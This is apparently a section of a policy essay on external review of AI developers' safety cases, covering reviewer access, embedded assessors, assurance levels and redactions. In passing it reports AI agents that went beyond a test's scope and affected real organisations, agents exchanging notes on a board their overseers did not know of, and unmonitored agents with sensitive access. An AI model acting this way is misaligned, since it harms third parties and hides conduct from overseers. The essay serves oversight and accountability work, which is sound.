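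The review's main limit is that the reviewers could not learn any new facts about the model. When they found no hazard analysis, they could not tell whether DeepMind had never written one or had written one but not published it. They spent much of their four person-months reconstructing such documents. They write that with closer contact they might have rejected the case early and asked for what was missing. They also applied the standard for a decision to release a model, although the case may have been only a research exercise.

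Even so, they found a serious weakness in the argument without any access. METR, which had access, discovered facts that readers could not have learned from the public report. Neither set of reviewers systematically tried to find out what customers and other testers knew.

### What the developer's files cannot reveal

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately left internet access on when it tested Claude Mythos 5, as was its standard practice at the time. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations.

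If nine in 43 is the typical rate, 20 runs under the same conditions would have about a 99% chance of showing the behaviour at least once. Anthropic therefore needed to know what happened under the institute's conditions, not to run many more of its own tests. A reviewer who reads only Anthropic's files cannot learn that before Anthropic does.

The way a developer frames its argument can also mislead a reviewer. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misalignment into eight claims, including one that Anthropic's analysis of possible threats is sufficient. That claim is about whether the analysis covers the relevant kinds of threat. None of the eight headings concerns whether Anthropic has collected what testers and customers know, so a reviewer who checks the claims one by one might never ask about that evidence.

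In 2025, METR took a step in the right direction by getting Anthropic's permission to talk to Apollo Research about Apollo's tests of an early version of Opus 4. A reviewer could do this systematically by asking testers, customers and independent researchers for, say, 20 randomly chosen reports that they sent to the developer over the past year, and looking for each one in the evidence register. If all 20 are there, she can be 95% confident that the developer is losing fewer than about 14% of such reports. If only 14 are there, the register is probably missing a substantial share, and she should read the other six to see what they have in common. She should also ask the same people what they found but never sent, because even a perfect register would not contain it.

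The following questions would expose most of the gaps.

| Question for the developer | How the reviewer can check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Which outsiders did you ask for evidence, and what did each of them reply? | Contact several of them, including one that refused | The list contains only testers that the developer paid |
| May I speak to them without you? | Read the contracts | The developer must attend or approve each conversation |
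| Do outside reports reach the people who write the safety case? | Trace reports from their senders to the register | A sender has a copy of a report that the register lacks |
| When you claim that there were no incidents, who would have noticed one? | Ask that person when she last looked | Nobody can name the person |
| Do your staff agree with your official answers? | Interview employees who have not seen the answers | Only volunteers are available |
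| Would the withheld passages change a reader's opinion? | Read both versions | They would, and the public version does not mention it |
| What has arrived since the coverage date? | Ask for all of it, sorted or not | Adverse findings are waiting for the next edition |

A developer can reasonably object to some of this, because a bank may have shared a finding on condition of anonymity, or a customer may not want calls from a stranger. In either case, the developer can forward the reviewer's questions and let the customer answer her directly. The reviewer should then report how many customers the developer contacted and how many answered.

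The question about who would have noticed an incident probably yields the most useful information for the least effort. If a reviewer had asked OpenAI's on-call staff this question in early July 2026, they might well have mentioned the test agents' message board, which the leaders responsible did not know about.

### Assessors inside the company

A reviewer who visits for a few weeks sees mostly what she knows to ask for. An embedded assessor works inside the company for longer and can notice things that nobody thought to document. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give such assessors "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so regardless of what others did (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). 春夏冬 reports that Sam Altman responded that OpenAI, which he heads, would do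 the same. Anthropic and other companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. That pledge is much weaker, because a company could satisfy it with an ordinary contract.

The terms on which assessors work therefore matter. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has tried to set minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. Anthropic's own conditions are expertise, independence, enough access to assess the risk, and freedom to publish. The company sorts its evaluators into three levels.

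| Level | What the evaluator sees | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough for a narrow investigation, as Anthropic decides | Anthropic must approve |
| 2 | More than at level 1 | No approval needed. Anthropic can demand removals in certain categories, and the evaluator can comment publicly on whether they were justified |
| 3 (METR's embedded team) | About as much as Anthropic's own risk assessors, including training and safeguards in operation | As at level 2 |

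Even at level 3, Anthropic excludes a few categories, such as customer data, legally privileged communications and the internal design of its models. It reasons that evaluators also work for its rivals, that a leak of the design would do great damage, and that the design seldom matters to a risk assessment. It allows exceptions where the design does matter. Anthropic also has the final say on whether a passage belongs to a category it can remove.

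Excluding customer data is understandable, but that is the evidence a safety case is most likely to lack. An assessor at Anthropic could find an unread transcript from an internal test, or learn from an engineer that a monitor had been off for months. But she would know no more than Anthropic's staff about what an agent did inside an electricity supplier's systems, and possibly less. An embedded assessor who also had the right to question customers and other testers would cover much more.

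Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI's November agreements with four assessors fall short of employee-level access. The difference matters because an employee can read a discussion nobody told her about, or ask a colleague why two supposedly separate agents are exchanging notes, while an assessor with a fixed list of documents and questions can't. When METR investigated the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, its agreement with OpenAI ruled out questions about how staff had handled the early signs.

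Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic even with full access, because it is not independent enough, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw.

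The objection about authority is the strongest. Anthropic compares embedded assessors to the examiners whom bank supervisors place inside the largest banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR wrote that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

Staffing is also a limit. Six people can read only a tiny part of the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched in 2026, so they will depend on Anthropic's tools, and probably on its models, to decide what to read. Still, METR's questions led Anthropic to correct its account of training pressure, and METR has published plenty of criticism, so Gyges overstates the case by denying it any meaningful influence. Nobody has yet tested whether METR's influence and criticism would continue if it found a reason to stop a profitable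 release.

Other evaluators have narrower roles. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reviewed the February report's section on chemical and biological risks. According to 春夏冬, SecureBio read the unredacted report and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 of its questions over two months. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture and pays it directly. Anthropic would prefer that a pooled fund or a government pay, but neither source of funding exists yet. Until one does, a paid evaluator has reason to worry that finding many problems will lose it the next contract.

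### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit's findings deserve. Readers can use them to compare a lightweight review with a year of work inside a company.

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. At this level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly reach conclusions about one system. At AAL-2, auditors see more internal information, take less on trust and assess the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all developers of advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 infeasible for now. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything significant.

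Jurkovic and colleagues' October review, written solely from an internal report, seems to fit AAL-1. METR's embedded team may come closer to AAL-2. The scale would prevent a company from presenting the two as equivalent.

Brundage and colleagues also want audits to state their assumptions and to lapse automatically when those assumptions stop being true. For example, a finding that a model's safeguards work would lapse if the company changed them. To stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, they propose standard terms of engagement and an oversight body for auditors, modelled on the one that supervises accounting firms in the United States. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in demand for audits. The paper's comparison with financial accounts and consumer products, which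 independent outsiders routinely check, is still fair.

The assurance levels mainly measure how well an auditor can see into the company and how little she has to trust it, so they leave out evidence that outsiders hold. Even if an auditor had established at AAL-4 that a developer was completely honest, she would not know about a successful attack that a bank's red team had kept to itself. When a safety case depends on outside evidence, the audit report should therefore give, next to its assurance level, the number of outside parties the auditor contacted and how many of them answered.

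### Checking claims or publishing evidence

People who favour stronger outside review disagree about its main purpose. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify what companies claim. They argue that publication alone is not enough, because many relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret.

Cotra thinks that producing and publishing more evidence matters more. If an auditor certifies a company's vague claim by a method nobody else can examine, the field learns almost nothing. The Brookings Institution argues that access alone is not evidence. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, says in EconoTimes that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

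METR's reviews partly support both sides. Checking revealed the miscounted survey answer and the training pressure that Anthropic had thought negligible, and publishing the same report would not have revealed either error. But in May 2026 the problem was a shortage of good evidence. METR could have verified every answer in the staff survey and still known very little about the risk, so it had to bring in its own test results.

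The November assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is harder to classify. METR had exceptional access, but it writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Cotra's argument is strong here, because people with other expertise might have seen something that METR and Anthropic missed. But Anthropic meant its redactions to avoid publishing ways to speed up AI research, and if the danger is that this research is moving too fast, publishing them could increase the risk being assessed.

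Reviewers should therefore judge redactions case by case. In its 2025 review, METR asked what Anthropic had withheld, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the balance between secrecy and transparency was reasonable, and whether anything withheld affected METR's disagreements with the report. It found the redactions small and justified. Those most important to its assessment covered how much more computing power Anthropic had used to train Opus 4 than to train an earlier model, and some differences between Opus 4 and 4.1. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a description of the kind of evidence it had shared, without the figures.

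The reviewers of the DeepMind case recommend much the same compromise, that a developer withholding evidence should state that it exists, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers. This does not always work. METR, for example, found some of the November redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

Companies sometimes voluntarily publish embarrassing evidence. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), lists several examples from Anthropic's August report, including unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources and a production training run that directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour. These admissions make it less likely that Anthropic hides everything unflattering, but a reader can't tell from them whether the report leaves out something worse. A reviewer with access is there to check for such omissions.

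Publishing a safety case's claims helps make the case complete in a way that verifying them does not, because people who hold contrary evidence can recognise a false claim only if they can read it. If a bank's red team has broken a model's safeguards, the bank will not contact an auditor it has never heard of, but it might well contact the developer or a journalist after reading a claim that no outsider has ever broken them. A developer should therefore publish precise claims even when it has to withhold the evidence for them.
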